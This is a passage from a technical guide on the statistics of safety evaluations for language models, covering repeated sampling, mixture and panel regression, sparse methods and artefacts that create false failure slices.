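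The failure probability can also change with temperature, so the 20 settings aren't repeats of the same trial. At temperature 0, Llama gave exactly the same text under all five seeds for 73% of prompts, so the repeats added almost no information. Anyone fitting a binomial model should use a single temperature above zero, preferably the one users will face.

Copyright requests stood out for their inconsistent replies. Larsen called a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 replies shared a label. By that measure, 89% of the 112 copyright prompts were unstable, compared with 22% of hacking prompts and none of the 15 self-harm prompts. The models complied with copyright requests 46% of the time. With one reply per prompt, an evaluator couldn't tell whether about half of these prompts always get compliance or each gets it about half of the time. Repeating the prompts showed that many get mixed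 replies. On average, a copyright prompt's most common label covered only 57% of its replies. The copyright prompts aren't a hidden group, though, because Larsen found them by searching for keywords.

His advice on sample size serves a different purpose from finding slices. For Llama 3.1, the majority label among three replies matched the majority among all 20 for 95% of prompts. In the fiction example, nearly every unit in either group has a safe majority, so majority labels would hide group B. An evaluator looking for slices should keep the failure counts.

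Broadwater and Broadwater used 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a benchmark organised around risks named in regulations and company policies. They collected five replies per prompt, and then 150 more in a separate run.

| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe replies, 5 per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Unsafe replies, 150 per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with at least one failure in 5 | 771 | 84 |
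| Prompts with at least one failure in 150 | 1,554 | 290 |
| Prompts with no failure in 5 but at least one in 150 | 790 | 214 |

The average hardly changed, but the number of prompts known to fail doubled for Qwen and more than tripled for Gemma. Sampling more replies per prompt will reveal more failing prompts even if there are no hidden groups, because a prompt that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of failing at least once in five replies and a 78% chance in 150.

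Even so, the counts rule out a single failure rate for all prompts, because the failures are concentrated on far fewer prompts than a single rate would produce. If every prompt failed 7.5% of the time on Qwen and 0.63% of the time on Gemma, practically all 5,694 would have failed at least once in 150 replies on Qwen, and about 3,500 would have on Gemma.

Broadwater and Broadwater then tested whether a prompt's features could help choose which prompts to test further. They trained a model of many small decision trees on the five-reply results, using a numerical representation of each prompt's meaning and 35 simple text measures. They scored each prompt with a model trained without any prompts of the same intent, then ranked the prompts that had not failed in five replies. For Qwen, 40.8% of the top tenth failed in the deeper run, compared with 16.0% of all the ranked prompts, a 2.54-fold gain.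 For Gemma, the gain was 1.87-fold. On Qwen, ranking prompts by their similarity to prompts that had already failed gave nearly as large a gain, 2.40-fold, while logistic regression on the tree model's features gave 1.63-fold.

This helps in choosing which prompts to test further, but three-quarters of the prompts on which Qwen newly failed were outside the top tenth, so a low rank does not show that a prompt is safe.

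Neither study shows that prompts fall into discrete groups. A ranking works whenever failure rates vary with the features, and an ordinary regression can model that too. The failure counts don't require groups either. For Qwen, a single beta distribution chosen to match the five-reply results predicts that about 1,460 prompts will fail at least once in 150 replies, close to the observed 1,554. For Gemma, the same method predicts about 210, well below the observed 290, so a beta distribution has the wrong shape, but another smooth distribution might fit.

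### Assigning whole units with panel regression

Economists call data with several observations per unit panel data, and they have adapted hard assignment to it. In panel clusterwise regression, all of a unit's outcomes must go to the same group. The method minimises

Σ_i Σ_t (y_it − x_it·β_k(i))²

where y_it is outcome t of unit i and k(i) is the group of unit i. The algorithm is ordinary hard assignment, except that it adds up a unit's squared errors over all its outcomes before assigning the unit.

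On pass-or-fail outcomes, this method ignores how rare a group is. If the developer in the fiction example already knew the true failure rates, the squared-error rule would put a unit in group B when more than 11% of its outcomes were failures, 11% being the midpoint between 2% and 20%. With 20 outcomes per unit, this happens to give the same cutoff as before, at least three failures. With five outcomes, the cutoff would be a single failure, and the developer would flag 336 members of group B and 913 members of group A.

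In a mixture of logistic regressions, the responsibilities (each unit's probabilities of belonging to each group) depend on group sizes through the mixing weights. They also depend on how many outcomes each unit has, which matters in logs where some users appear far more often than others. A user with only two framed requests has at most an 84% probability of belonging to group B, and reaches it only if both fail.

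Much of the theory for panel data assumes that the groups differ enough for the method to recover every unit's group as the number of observations per unit grows, which makes ordinary significance tests valid in large samples. Akgün and Okui (2026), in *Robust Inference Methods for Latent Group Panel Models under Possible Group Non-Separation*, simulated a case where this assumption fails, with 120 units that had identical coefficients and 20 or 50 observations each. They forced the method to split the units into two groups, then tested whether the groups' coefficients were equal. An ordinary test at the 5% level wrongly rejected equality in every simulation, because the method had already sorted the units to make the groups differ.

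Akgün and Okui's correction compares the observed difference only with differences that could arise in datasets that lead to the same grouping. It reduced false rejections to 6% or 7%. The corrected tests still rejected a false hypothesis in at least 95% of simulations, though that hypothesis was far from the truth. Akgün and Okui note that Wan and colleagues independently developed a related test in 2025 of whether two given groups are the same.

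An evaluator may care more about one user than about the groups. In *Inference methods for unit-specific coefficients in panel data models*, Nishi and Okui (2026) list the groups a unit (here, a user) could plausibly belong to, then build a confidence interval for the unit's coefficient that allows for all of them. One version combines the plausible groups' intervals and may have gaps. The other always gives a single interval, which can be much wider.

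They applied this to the effect of minimum wages on restaurant employment in the 50 US states and the District of Columbia, divided into four groups. Even with 66 quarters of data, 22 of the 51 had more than one plausible group, and three could have belonged to any of the four. Colorado, Nebraska, South Dakota and Utah appeared to have significant negative effects when their assigned groups were treated as certain, but none of these effects remained significant once the intervals allowed for other groups.

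Both methods are for linear regressions, and Nishi and Okui leave nonlinear models to future work. An evaluator could use the methods on harm scores, but neither is guaranteed to work for a logistic mixture fitted to failures. It would still be useful to list the plausible groups for each user, because a single label hides the uncertainty about which group the user belongs to.

### Beta mixtures for a few trials

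In the fiction example, when replies were independent and the judge was reliable, variation within groups inflated the count of flagged units the most. Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (November 2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, account for this variation by giving each task its own success probability, drawn from a mixture of up to four beta distributions. They choose the number of distributions by BIC. For safety tests, one can count unsafe replies instead of successes.

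The method is good at predicting results over many attempts. From five trials per task, Tironi and colleagues estimated results over 60 attempts, such as the chance that all 60 succeed. On a set of 3,600 science questions, the average error was 1.4 percentage points, compared with 13.7 when they calculated the results from each task's observed success rate alone. On competition mathematics sets of 30 tasks, it was 4.8 points compared with 12.9. Direct estimates are more accurate once an evaluator has run as many trials per task as the number of attempts being predicted.

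The method is less informative about groups. A mixture of H beta distributions has 3H − 1 parameters, and m trials per task can determine them only if 3H − 1 ≤ m, so two beta distributions need five trials per task. Two groups with fixed rates need only three. Selection by BIC gave a single distribution in 95% of all fits. On the science questions, it gave a single distribution in every fit with five trials, but two or more in 75% of fits with at least 35 trials. Many of the single-distribution results may therefore reflect too little data.

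A single beta distribution can also contain two clusters. When both of its parameters are below 1, the curve rises towards both 0 and 1, so most tasks either nearly always fail or nearly always succeed. The curve that matched Qwen's results above has this shape, with most prompts near zero and a few near certain failure. The number of distributions chosen doesn't show how many kinds of unit there are.

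The method uses no features, so it can't find what triggers the failures, but it can serve as a check on latent-subgroup regression. If a single beta distribution of failure rates fits the failure counts at given feature values as well as two fixed rates do, the counts alone give little reason to believe in discrete groups.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose the evaluator can afford a total of T replies and must choose how many to collect from each unit. If the aim is to estimate the average failure rate and new units cost nothing extra, one reply per unit is best. With m replies per unit, the variance of the estimate is

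(m·V_between + V_within) / T

where V_between is the variance of failure rates across units and V_within is the average variance of outcomes within a unit. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026), which compares models by the probabilities they assign to replies, derives this form for its own estimates and reaches the same conclusion.

A new prompt usually takes extra compute. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) points out that a model must process a new prompt before replying, whereas further replies to the same prompt can reuse that work. Under its cautious bound, the best number of replies per prompt grows as c^(2/3), where c is the resources needed to add a unit divided by those needed for a reply. If the variances within and between units are known, the usual formula for two-stage sampling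 gives √(c·V_within/V_between) replies per unit. For framed requests in the fiction example, this is about 4 replies when c = 1 and about 13 when c = 10.

The best division is different when the goal is to find group B. The next table shows five ways to divide 10,000 framed replies, using the most accurate rule for each.

| Replies per unit | Units | Members of B tested | Members of B found | False alarms | Standard error of the average failure rate |
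|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 500 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 points |
| 5 | 2,000 | 100 | 26 | 7 | 0.19 points |
| 10 | 1,000 | 50 | 31 | 15 | 0.20 points |
| 20 | 500 | 25 | 20 | 3 | 0.24 points |
| 50 | 200 | 10 | 9 or 10 | 0 | 0.32 points |

For a fixed total number of replies, collecting ten per unit instead of one makes the average only slightly less precise and lets the evaluator identify some members of a hidden group. With more than ten, the labels become more reliable, but the evaluator tests too few members of a rare group. Repetition also helps detect whether a second group exists. In Hayashida and Sugasawa's calculations for a small separation between groups, the same total number of replies gave about 80 times as much evidence with ten replies per unit as with one.

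The evaluator can do better by collecting the replies in two stages. Suppose each unit first gets five replies, and only units with at least one failure get another 15. The same 10,000 replies then cover about 1,450 units. With the rule of three, the evaluator would find about 43 members of group B, with 6 false alarms. That is more members than in any row of the table, and fewer false alarms than in the row with ten replies.

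Under this plan, a third of group B's units have no failures in their first five replies, so the evaluator never samples them again. Rules for allocating samples to estimate an average can have the same problem. *Position* (2025), an argument for basing AI evaluation on a theory of capability, proposes running a small pilot and then allocating further samples in proportion to each question's estimated standard deviation. A unit with no failures in the pilot has an estimated standard deviation of zero, so it would get no more samples.

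Rules that use earlier replies to decide which prompt to sample next can leave a different kind of gap, because they may not sample some prompts at all. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) tested a method that always samples the prompt expected to be most informative. On JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, the method had not sampled 24% of the prompts after using a budget that averaged three replies per prompt. Until those prompts are sampled, their estimates rest entirely on prior assumptions.

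An evaluator looking for a rare slice should therefore sample a few replies for every unit first, and reserve part of the second stage for units that haven't failed. A ranking like Broadwater and Broadwater's can help choose these units if the features predict failure. In the fiction example, the features don't indicate which requests belong to group B, so choosing at random among the framed requests would work just as well.

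## What happens when there are many features and the groups overlap in them?

A logistic mixture with K groups and p features has K(p + 1) coefficients, counting the intercepts, and K − 1 free mixing weights. With two groups and ten yes-or-no tags, the model has 23 parameters. Many evaluators instead describe a prompt by its embedding, a list of perhaps 1,000 numbers that a language model computes to represent the text's meaning. With two groups, the mixture then has 2,003 parameters, more than most safety logs have enough data to estimate.

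In the fiction example, 10,000 units produce about 245 failures. With 1,000 features, BIC could never select a second group on these data. The second group would add 1,002 parameters, which would increase the BIC penalty by 1,002 × log(10,000), or about 9,200 points. Even a model that predicted every outcome perfectly would improve −2 log L by only about 2,300 over an intercept-only model. With continuous scores, the opposite mistake is possible, and BIC can select a second group that isn't real. Group B has 500 units, and a regression with 1,001 coefficients can fit 500 scores exactly, even if the scores are random numbers.

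### Setting most coefficients to zero

An evaluator can reduce the number of parameters by assuming that only a few features matter. The lasso builds this assumption into a regression by adding a penalty proportional to the absolute size of each coefficient, which sets weak coefficients to exactly zero. Städler, Bühlmann and van de Geer (2010), in *L1-Penalization for Mixture Regression Models*, extended it to mixtures with continuous outcomes. Their method minimises

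−(1/n) log L + λ Σ_k π_k^γ Σ_j |β_kj| / σ_k

where L is the likelihood, β_kj is the coefficient of feature j in group k, and σ_k is that group's noise level. A larger λ sets more coefficients to zero, and the analyst chooses it by BIC or by predicting held-out data. EM computes the responsibilities as before, and its refitting step becomes a weighted lasso for each group.

The exponent γ controls how much the penalty depends on group size, which matters for rare groups. With γ = 0, the penalty ignores group size. Relative to the amount of data in each group, the penalty on a 5% group's coefficients is then 19 times that on a 95% group's, so the fit may remove a rare group's triggers first. With γ = 1, the penalty is proportional to the amount of data in each group. Städler and colleagues prefer γ = 1/2 or 1 when group sizes differ greatly, but their proof that the algorithm converges to a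 stationary point covers only γ = 0.

Dividing by σ_k makes the penalty rise as a group's noise level shrinks, which normally stops the group from collapsing onto a few points. The proof assumes that no score is exactly zero. A group made up of zeros can be fitted with all its coefficients at zero, so its penalty stays at zero however small its noise becomes. If an evaluator gives many exact zeros, the model therefore still needs the lower limit on noise described earlier.

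The penalty greatly improved prediction in simulations by Städler and colleagues. One design had 100 records in two equal groups, with five relevant features whose coefficients were 3 in one group and −1 in the other. The remaining features were irrelevant. The unpenalised mixture predicted new data worse with 20 features in total than the penalised one did with 125. Choosing the number of groups by BIC, with only non-zero coefficients counted, gave the correct two groups in all 100 runs with 25 features and in 92 runs with 75. In the fiction example, counting this way would reduce BIC's penalty for a second group with three relevant features from 9,200 points to about 46.

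The theoretical error bound is of order s·log³n·log(max(p, n))/n, where s is the number of non-zero coefficients, p is the number of features and n is the number of records. Adding irrelevant features doesn't change this expression as long as there are fewer features than records. But at 10,000 records it is about 0.72s before constants, so the bound guarantees little. The bound also applies only to the best possible fit, and the algorithm may stop at a worse one.

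The bound doesn't apply to single pass-or-fail outcomes either. Its proof requires that the distribution of outcomes at each value of the features determine every group's prediction there. For a single pass-or-fail outcome, that distribution is just one failure probability, which isn't enough to determine them all.

Sparsity is easier to defend for named tags than for embeddings. Individual numbers in an embedding rarely have a clear meaning, so a trigger such as fictional framing may involve hundreds of them.

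### When fast algorithms need more data

Even if only s features matter, a fast algorithm may need far more data to find them than an exhaustive search would. Fan, Liu and colleagues studied this in *Curse of Heterogeneity* (2018) for continuous scores and two equally common groups with opposite coefficients, β and −β. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the squared length of β divided by the noise variance. Their results for weak signals, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, are as follows.

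| Number of records | Can an algorithm detect the mixture? |
|---|---|
| Below s/SNR² | No |
| Between s/SNR² and s²/SNR² | Yes, but only with impractically long computation |
| Above s²/SNR² | Yes, quickly |

An exhaustive search for 10 relevant features among 1,000 would cover about 2.6 × 10²³ sets of features. Fan and colleagues call the pattern in the table "more data, less computation", because a fast method is enough when the sample is larger.

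The required sample size grows with s² rather than s because the sign is hidden. Suppose β has length 1 and its s non-zero coefficients are equal in size, so each is 1/√s in size. In an ordinary regression, the average of x_j·y is then 1/√s in size for a relevant feature, with a random error of about 1/√n, so the signal stands out once n is larger than about s. In the mixture, the positive and negative effects cancel and this average is zero. The analyst has to use y² instead, which gives each relevant feature a signal of size 1/s. The random error is still about 1/√n, so n must be larger than about s².

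Arpino and Venkataramanan (2023), in *Statistical-Computational Tradeoffs in Mixed Sparse Linear Regression*, found that this difficulty is confined to a narrow case. Detection is hard when the groups are equally common and have exactly opposite coefficients. Finding the exact set of relevant features is also hard when equally common groups have opposite coefficients on a substantial share of those features. Outside these cases, a simple screening method usually works. For each feature, it calculates

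|Σ_i x_ij y_i| / √(Σ_i y_i²)

and keeps the feature if the result exceeds roughly √(2 log 2p), which is 3.9 for 1,000 features. The analyst can then fit the mixture to the remaining features with the low-dimensional algorithms described earlier.

Screening needs on the order of s(1 + 1/SNR) log p records, as ordinary sparse regression does. The hard case needs about s²(1 + 1/SNR)², up to logarithmic factors. With s = 10 relevant features out of p = 1,000 and an SNR of 0.1, that is about 760 records for screening and 12,000 for the hard case, ignoring constants.

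Screening works because a feature's correlation with the score depends on its average coefficient, π₁β₁j + π₂β₂j. A trigger that affects only one group has a non-zero average coefficient, so a typical safety slice isn't in the hard case, where the average is zero. Finding it can still take many records. If the trigger affects 5% of units, its average coefficient is 5% of its coefficient in that group. The number of records that Arpino and Venkataramanan's guarantee requires grows with the inverse square of this share, so it is 400 times what it would be if the trigger affected everyone.

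The evidence that no fast algorithm can do better is strong but incomplete. Fan and colleagues' proof doesn't rely on an unproven conjecture, but it covers only algorithms that access the data through averages of chosen functions. Arpino and Venkataramanan rely on the conjecture that if low-degree polynomials of the data can't solve such a problem, no fast algorithm can. They also note that algorithms from cryptography have beaten predicted limits of this kind in some problems without noise. A recent review, *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), advises reading all computational bounds critically, partly because many hardness results describe the worst case rather than typical data.

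*Efficient reductions from a Gaussian source with applications to statistical-computational tradeoffs* (Lou, Bresler and Pananjady, 2025) extends the hard case to models with no hidden groups. It gives a fast method for turning each score from the opposite-coefficient mixture into a score whose average is f(x·β), where f is a symmetric function such as a square. The method doesn't require knowing β or the unit's group. A fast algorithm for the symmetric model would therefore also solve the mixture problem fast, which is impossible if a variant of the planted clique conjecture is true. (Planted clique is the problem of finding a small, fully connected set of points hidden in a random network.) The result requires s to be small compared with n^(1/6), which is less than 5 for 10,000 records.

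Losing the sign causes the difficulty whether or not there are groups, so an evaluator who suspects that triggers cancel can't avoid it by replacing the mixture with a single curved regression. These theorems concern continuous scores, but pass-or-fail data have a similar problem. When failures are rare, opposite triggers produce a U-shape, which a screen for straight-line effects would miss.

### Groups that share features and units that share groups

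Groups can overlap in two ways. They can occupy the same region of feature space, as in the fiction example, where both groups contain the same kinds of requests. Or one unit can belong partly to several groups, as when a user writes sometimes like one kind of user and sometimes like another.

Luo, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Regression-based heterogeneity analysis to identify overlapping subgroup structure in high-dimensional data*, developed a method for partial membership. Each unit i has a membership vector (u_1i, …, u_Ki) whose entries add up to 1, and its expected score is the average of the groups' predictions, weighted by these entries. The method minimises

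Σ_i Σ_k u_ki² (y_i − x_i·β_k)² + Σ_k λ_k Σ_j |β_kj| + γ Σ_i Σ_{k≥2} (u_(k)i − u_(k−1)i)²

where u_(1)i, …, u_(K)i are the unit's weights in increasing order. The middle term is the lasso penalty. The last term, in which γ is a new tuning constant, moves the weights towards equality unless the data strongly favour one group. The algorithm alternates between a lasso for each group and an update of the membership weights.

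With two groups, setting the derivative to zero gives the update directly. If e₁ and e₂ are a unit's squared errors from the two regressions, its weight for group 1 is

u₁ = (e₂ + 2γ) / (e₁ + e₂ + 4γ)

For squared errors of 1 and 9, the weight is 0.90 when γ = 0, 0.79 when γ = 1 and 0.58 when γ = 10. These weights don't directly estimate the true shares. With γ = 0 and no noise, a unit that belongs 70% to group 1 gets a weight of 0.7²/(0.7² + 0.3²), or 0.84.

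In simulations with 1,000 features and 200 records, the method found relevant features much more reliably than competing methods. The next table gives averages over 100 runs for two designs. In the first, a fifth of the units belonged partly to both groups. In the second, every unit belonged to one of two equally common groups.

| Method | Relevant features found, partial membership | Irrelevant features kept | Relevant features found, separate groups | Irrelevant features kept |
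|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership vectors | 90% | 0.1% | 100% | 0.1% |
| Lasso-penalised mixture | 41% | 13.8% | 43% | 3.0% |
| Penalised mixture of experts | 36% | 0.2% | 32% | 0.0% |

Much of this advantage may come from the starting point. Luo and colleagues divide the features into small sets, fit two groups to each set, and use the features from the best-fitting sets to choose the initial groups. In a noisier version of the first design, the method found 84% of the relevant features from this start, compared with 42% from the best of 50 random starts. With only 10 features, the figures were 99% and 95%.

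The problems were also easy in other ways. In the design with separate groups, 200 records were ample because s = 3 and s² is only 9, even though two of the three relevant features had opposite coefficients, which is the hard case for finding them. The separation between the groups was about 17 times the noise. When Luo and colleagues generated data with a squared feature but fitted straight lines, the method tended to choose too many groups.

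An evaluator can't tell from one pass-or-fail outcome whether a unit belongs partly to group B. Suppose a unit has a 30% share in B, and its failure rate is the average of the groups' failure rates, weighted by its share in each. It has the same probability of failing as a unit with a 30% chance of belonging wholly to B. The evaluator needs several outcomes from the same unit to distinguish the two cases.

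### Placing a new prompt

A plain mixture can't assign a prompt to a group before the model answers it, because without an outcome it has only the mixing weights, which are the same for every prompt. *Sequential estimation for mixture of regression models for heterogeneous population* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2024) raises the same objection in medicine, where a doctor wants to know a patient's subtype before choosing a treatment.

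A gating model solves this problem if the features predict group membership. Suppose group B still contains 5% of requests and the groups fail at the same rates as before, but 10% of requests are about chemistry, and 40% of those belong to group B.

| Requests | Share in group B | Failure rate, plain | Failure rate, framed as fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 40% | 2% | 9.2% |
| Other subjects | 1.1% | 2% | 2.2% |
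| All requests | 5% | 2% | 2.9% |

For two groups, the gating model is usually a logistic regression, and here its features would include a tag for chemistry. With gating, the mixture can forecast a failure rate of 9.2% for a framed chemistry request and 2.2% for other framed requests before the model replies. Without gating, it forecasts 2.9% for both.

Leaving out the gating model can also distort the coefficients. Suppose group B makes up 5% of requests and fails 20% of the time, group A fails 2% of the time, and framing has no effect on either. If half of all requests are framed, including all of B's, framed requests fail 3.8% of the time and unframed ones 2%. A mixture without a gating model assumes that membership is unrelated to the features, so this difference would appear as an effect of framing. Berger and Tutz (2015) compared finite mixtures with a tree-based method that clusters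 units with the same effect on the outcome. The tree-based method did better, particularly when the hidden differences were correlated with the features. However, it estimates effects for individual units, so it needs several observations of each.

You et al. combine gating with a search that finds one group at a time. At each step, they fit a regression for one group and a catch-all distribution for everyone else, then repeat the process on what remains. The analyst doesn't need to choose the number of groups in advance. For continuous safety scores, the first step would probably find the majority and leave any smaller group in the remainder. But their theory requires each group's mixing weight to stay above some minimum, and they state that the method can't identify a group with a very small weight.

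Another family of methods gives every unit its own coefficients and penalises differences between them until units merge into groups. Chen, Chen and colleagues point out in *Subgroup identification and membership prediction* that these methods generally can't place new units. Their alternative merges only units with similar features, then trains a classifier (a support vector machine) to draw boundaries between the resulting groups and place new units by which side they fall on. This relies on similar units usually belonging to the same group. It would not work in the original fiction example, because both groups contain the same requests and no boundary separates them.

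### Why joint mixtures may find topics

A joint mixture models the features as well as the outcomes. Each group has its own distribution of features, p_k(x), and its own regression. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a new prompt belongs to group k as

π_k p_k(x) / Σ_j π_j p_j(x)

This works like a gating model, but the groups the algorithm finds depend on the distributions of features as well as the outcomes. Lartigue and Mukherjee (2022) explain in *Scalable Regularised Joint Mixture Models* that the outcome becomes irrelevant to the grouping as the number of features grows, because the model treats it as one more variable.

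In the fiction example, a failure on a framed request adds log 10, or 2.3, to the log-odds of group B, and a safe reply subtracts only 0.2. If prompts on two topics differ by a tenth of a standard deviation in each of 1,000 independent embedding features, these small differences together add 5 on average to the log-odds of a prompt's true topic. Separating cooking from chemistry therefore raises the likelihood more than separating safe prompts from risky ones, even if the model fails equally often on both topics.

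Lartigue and Mukherjee's remedy first compresses the features to q dimensions, usually with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the features vary most. It then raises the features' probability density to the power 1/T, with T = q by default, so that all the features together count about as much as the outcome. In the topic example, setting T = 1,000 without compressing the features would reduce their average contribution from 5 to 0.005.

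They report that the reweighting preserves important signals in high dimensions, but neither part guarantees that the groups found will be related to safety. Prompts may still vary most by topic, and the compression may remove a rare trigger. Choosing T also means choosing how much the outcome should matter, so an evaluator should check whether the groups change when T does.

### Could an ordinary regression find the same slices?

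When each unit has one pass-or-fail outcome, the data determine only the failure probability at each value of the features. A flexible regression can estimate that directly, without hidden groups. In the chemistry example, a logistic regression with terms for framing, chemistry and their combination reproduces all four failure rates exactly. With 10,000 units, half of them framed, the developer would expect 46 failures among the 500 framed chemistry requests, compared with 10 at the usual 2% rate, so the slice is easy to find without a mixture.

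If the features don't predict membership, neither method can locate the slice in advance. A mixture can still calculate a responsibility from a unit's own outcome, but the result depends on which description of the groups the fit happens to return. Three of the descriptions given earlier fit the original example equally well, with smaller groups of 5%, 1% and 10% of units. The probability that a failing framed request belongs to the smaller group is 34%, 32% and 7% respectively. If group A never failed, every failing unit would certainly belong to B, but the list of identified members would then be the same as the list of failures.

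Decision trees can also fit a separate regression to each group. One common procedure fits a single regression, tests whether its coefficients change with each feature, splits the data on the feature with the strongest change, and repeats this within each part. *Generalised Linear Model Trees with Global Additive Effects* (Seibold, Hothorn and Zeileis, 2016) extended such trees so that some coefficients stay the same in every group. In data from a mathematics exam with two versions, the extended tree found a small subgroup of students who were at a disadvantage, after adjusting for overall ability. Because the tree defines each group by its features, it can assign a new student to a group without using an exam result.

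When its assumptions are right, a mixture could make better use of limited data than a logistic regression with every pairwise combination of features, because with many features it has far fewer parameters. A two-group mixture with gating on the same p features has 3(p + 1) parameters. For ten features, that is 33, compared with 56 for the regression. For 1,000 features, it is 3,003, compared with 500,501. A tree or lasso regression avoids much of this disadvantage by including only the combinations it needs, although with 499,500 possible pairs, some will look important by chance.

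A mixture can also, in principle, separate how common a weakness is from how severe it is. The 9.2% failure rate for framed chemistry requests could mean 40% of them fail 20% of the time and the rest fail 2% of the time, or that all of them fail 9.2% of the time. An ordinary regression gives the same estimate in both cases. With enough continuous features, a mixture can sometimes distinguish them, but only if the log-odds are linear in the features, as it assumes.

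The case for ordinary regression therefore holds for finding slices from single pass-or-fail outcomes. It does not hold for continuous scores or repeated outcomes, which can show groups that an average hides. For the chemistry requests, a developer could choose 100 framed prompts and send each one 20 times. If every prompt fails 9.2% of the time, about 15 prompts would have no failures. If 40% of the prompts fail 20% of the time and the rest fail 2% of the time, about 41 would have none. However, gradual variation between prompts would also raise the number above 15.

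## How can a real slice be told from an artefact of the fit?

A two-group mixture can fit much better than a single regression even when the units don't fall into groups, because the single regression may be wrong in some other way. Chance can also produce false groups, since some split of a limited sample will always improve the fit. New data will reveal which groups came from chance, but if the true effect is curved or the judge misreads certain texts, the same false groups will appear every time.

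### A curved effect with no groups

Suppose a judge scores the harm in each reply from 0 to 100, and short, medium and long requests are equally common. Scores average 10 for short and medium requests and 50 for long ones, with normally distributed noise that has a standard deviation of 5. Every unit follows this pattern, so there are no hidden groups. An evaluator who codes length as −1, 0 and 1 and assumes linear effects would get the following fits.

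| Length | Actual average | Single line | Mixture, first group | Mixture, second group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10 | 3 | 10 | −30 |
| Medium | 10 | 23 | 10 | 10 |
| Long | 50 | 43 | 10 | 50 |

The single line misses all three averages, while each of the mixture's two lines passes through two of them. With 1,000 units, the mixture lowers −2 log L by about 590, and its three extra parameters add only 21 to the BIC penalty. BIC therefore favours two groups by about 570 points. The evaluator might report that length has no effect on half the units and a strong effect on the other half.

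A single regression that includes squared length does far better than the mixture, by about 940 BIC points, but the evaluator will only learn this by fitting it. Van Horn, Jaki and colleagues point out more generally, in *Evaluating differential effects using regression interactions and regression mixture models*, that straight lines within groups can correspond to a curve in the whole population.

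Comparing the predicted and actual spread of scores at each length would reveal the mistake. According to the mixture, half of the long requests should score about 10 and half of the short ones about −30, a score outside the scale. The responsibilities don't reveal the mistake here, because they are close to 100% for every short and long request.

A gating model would hide the artefact again if it lets group membership depend on length. The mixture can then put all short requests in one group and all long requests in the other, and its predictions become correct. The only remaining test is whether a single curved regression fits the data equally well with fewer parameters.

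### Noise with the wrong shape

Most mixtures assume bell-curve noise, but harm scores are often skewed, because a model that usually refuses gets many scores near zero and a few high ones. A narrow bell curve and a wide one can fit these scores better than a single curve, even if every unit follows the same regression. *Class enumeration false positive in skew-t family of continuous growth mixture models* points out that researchers use mixtures both to find subgroups and to approximate oddly shaped distributions, but choose the number of groups with the same statistics in both cases.

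*A Skew-Normal Mixture Regression Model* reports that, in simulations, even slight departures from bell-curve noise can produce false groups, and that information criteria such as BIC were no use for choosing the number of groups unless the noise followed a perfect bell curve. A version of the model that allows skewed noise found the right number when the skew was absent or mild, but not when it was severe.

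Kim and colleagues simulated two groups with different amounts of noise, then fitted models that forced the amounts to be equal. They ran 1,000 simulations per condition, with 3,000 records each. When the groups differed in their response to two uncorrelated features and the difference in noise was large, BIC selected a false third group in every run. With a single feature, BIC selected the correct two groups in 68% of runs, but the two-group model's estimates were badly wrong.

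| | True value | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Share of units in the weak-effect group | 50% | 14.7% |
| Slope in the weak-effect group | 0.20 | −0.22 |
| Slope in the strong-effect group | 0.70 | 0.57 |

The weak-effect group had more noise, so forcing both groups to have equal noise moved its most extreme units into the other group. Most of those were units whose scores happened to rise with the feature. Among the units that remained, scores fell as the feature increased, so a harmful feature appeared protective.

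Kim and colleagues recommend letting each group have its own noise level by default. This requires the lower limit on noise described earlier and can make small samples harder to fit. In *The Impact of Imposing Equality Constraints on Residual Variances Across Classes*, up to 3% of such fits with one feature and 300 records failed to converge, whereas every fit with equal noise converged. Convergence is therefore not evidence that the noise assumption is right.

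Extra groups can appear even when the regression is correct. In *Conditional Selective Inference for the Selected Groups in Panel Data*, Wan, Sun and Xu (2026) simulated three real groups among 100 units with 15 observations each. A standard clustering method found more than three groups in 497 of 500 runs with normally distributed noise. They suspect the method's penalty for extra groups was too weak. Raising the observations per unit to 50 reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

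### Omitted variables, duplicates and judge errors

A mixture can also return a group that differs in behaviour but isn't hidden, because the evaluator's tags already identify it. For example, if fictional framing raises the failure rate only for chemistry requests, and the regression leaves out the interaction between the two tags, the mixture may return a group of mostly chemistry requests.

Groups may differ in their features as well as their regressions. Lamont, Vermunt and Van Horn, in *Regression mixture models*, found that the main risks of ignoring this were finding false extra groups and getting group sizes wrong. Van Horn and colleagues cite this work as evidence that the problems are rarely serious, and suggest adding the link between features and groups as a check after the main fit.

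Near-duplicate prompts exaggerate the evidence for whatever pattern they contain. Suppose adding a second group with three extra parameters improves −2 log L by 10 on 1,000 records. The BIC penalty is 21, so the model without the second group has the lower (better) BIC. If every record appeared ten times, the improvement would be 100 and the penalty 28, and the model with the second group would have the lower BIC, despite there being no new information. Variants of a template have the same effect to a lesser degree, because they aren't exact copies.

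Errors by the judge can create a false slice. Suppose that in the fiction example all units really fail 2% of the time, but for 5% of them the judge marks about 18% of safe replies to framed requests as unsafe. The recorded failure rates are then the same as if group B existed, so we cannot distinguish the two situations using only the judge's labels.

People can quickly tell a real slice from one produced by the judge's errors by reading the replies in it that the judge marked as unsafe. Only about 2 in every 20 will really be unsafe if the judge's errors produced the slice, compared with nearly all 20 if the slice is real and the judge is accurate.

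### Why the groups always differ significantly

After finding two groups, an evaluator may want to test whether their coefficients differ by more than chance. An ordinary significance test isn't valid for this, because the algorithm used the same outcomes to form the groups.

In the earlier example, where the feature affects nobody, hard assignment still produced slopes of about 0.64 and −0.64. An ordinary test would put the difference between them at about 8 standard errors with 100 units and about 26 with 1,000, so a larger sample makes the false result look more convincing.

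Wan and colleagues showed the same thing on 1,000 simulated datasets, each containing 100 units with identical slopes. They split the units into two groups by clustering and tested whether the groups' slopes were equal. Almost all the p-values were near zero. When they instead fixed the groups in advance, as the first 40 units and the other 60, the p-values were distributed as expected for equal slopes.

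### Fresh outcomes and held-out units

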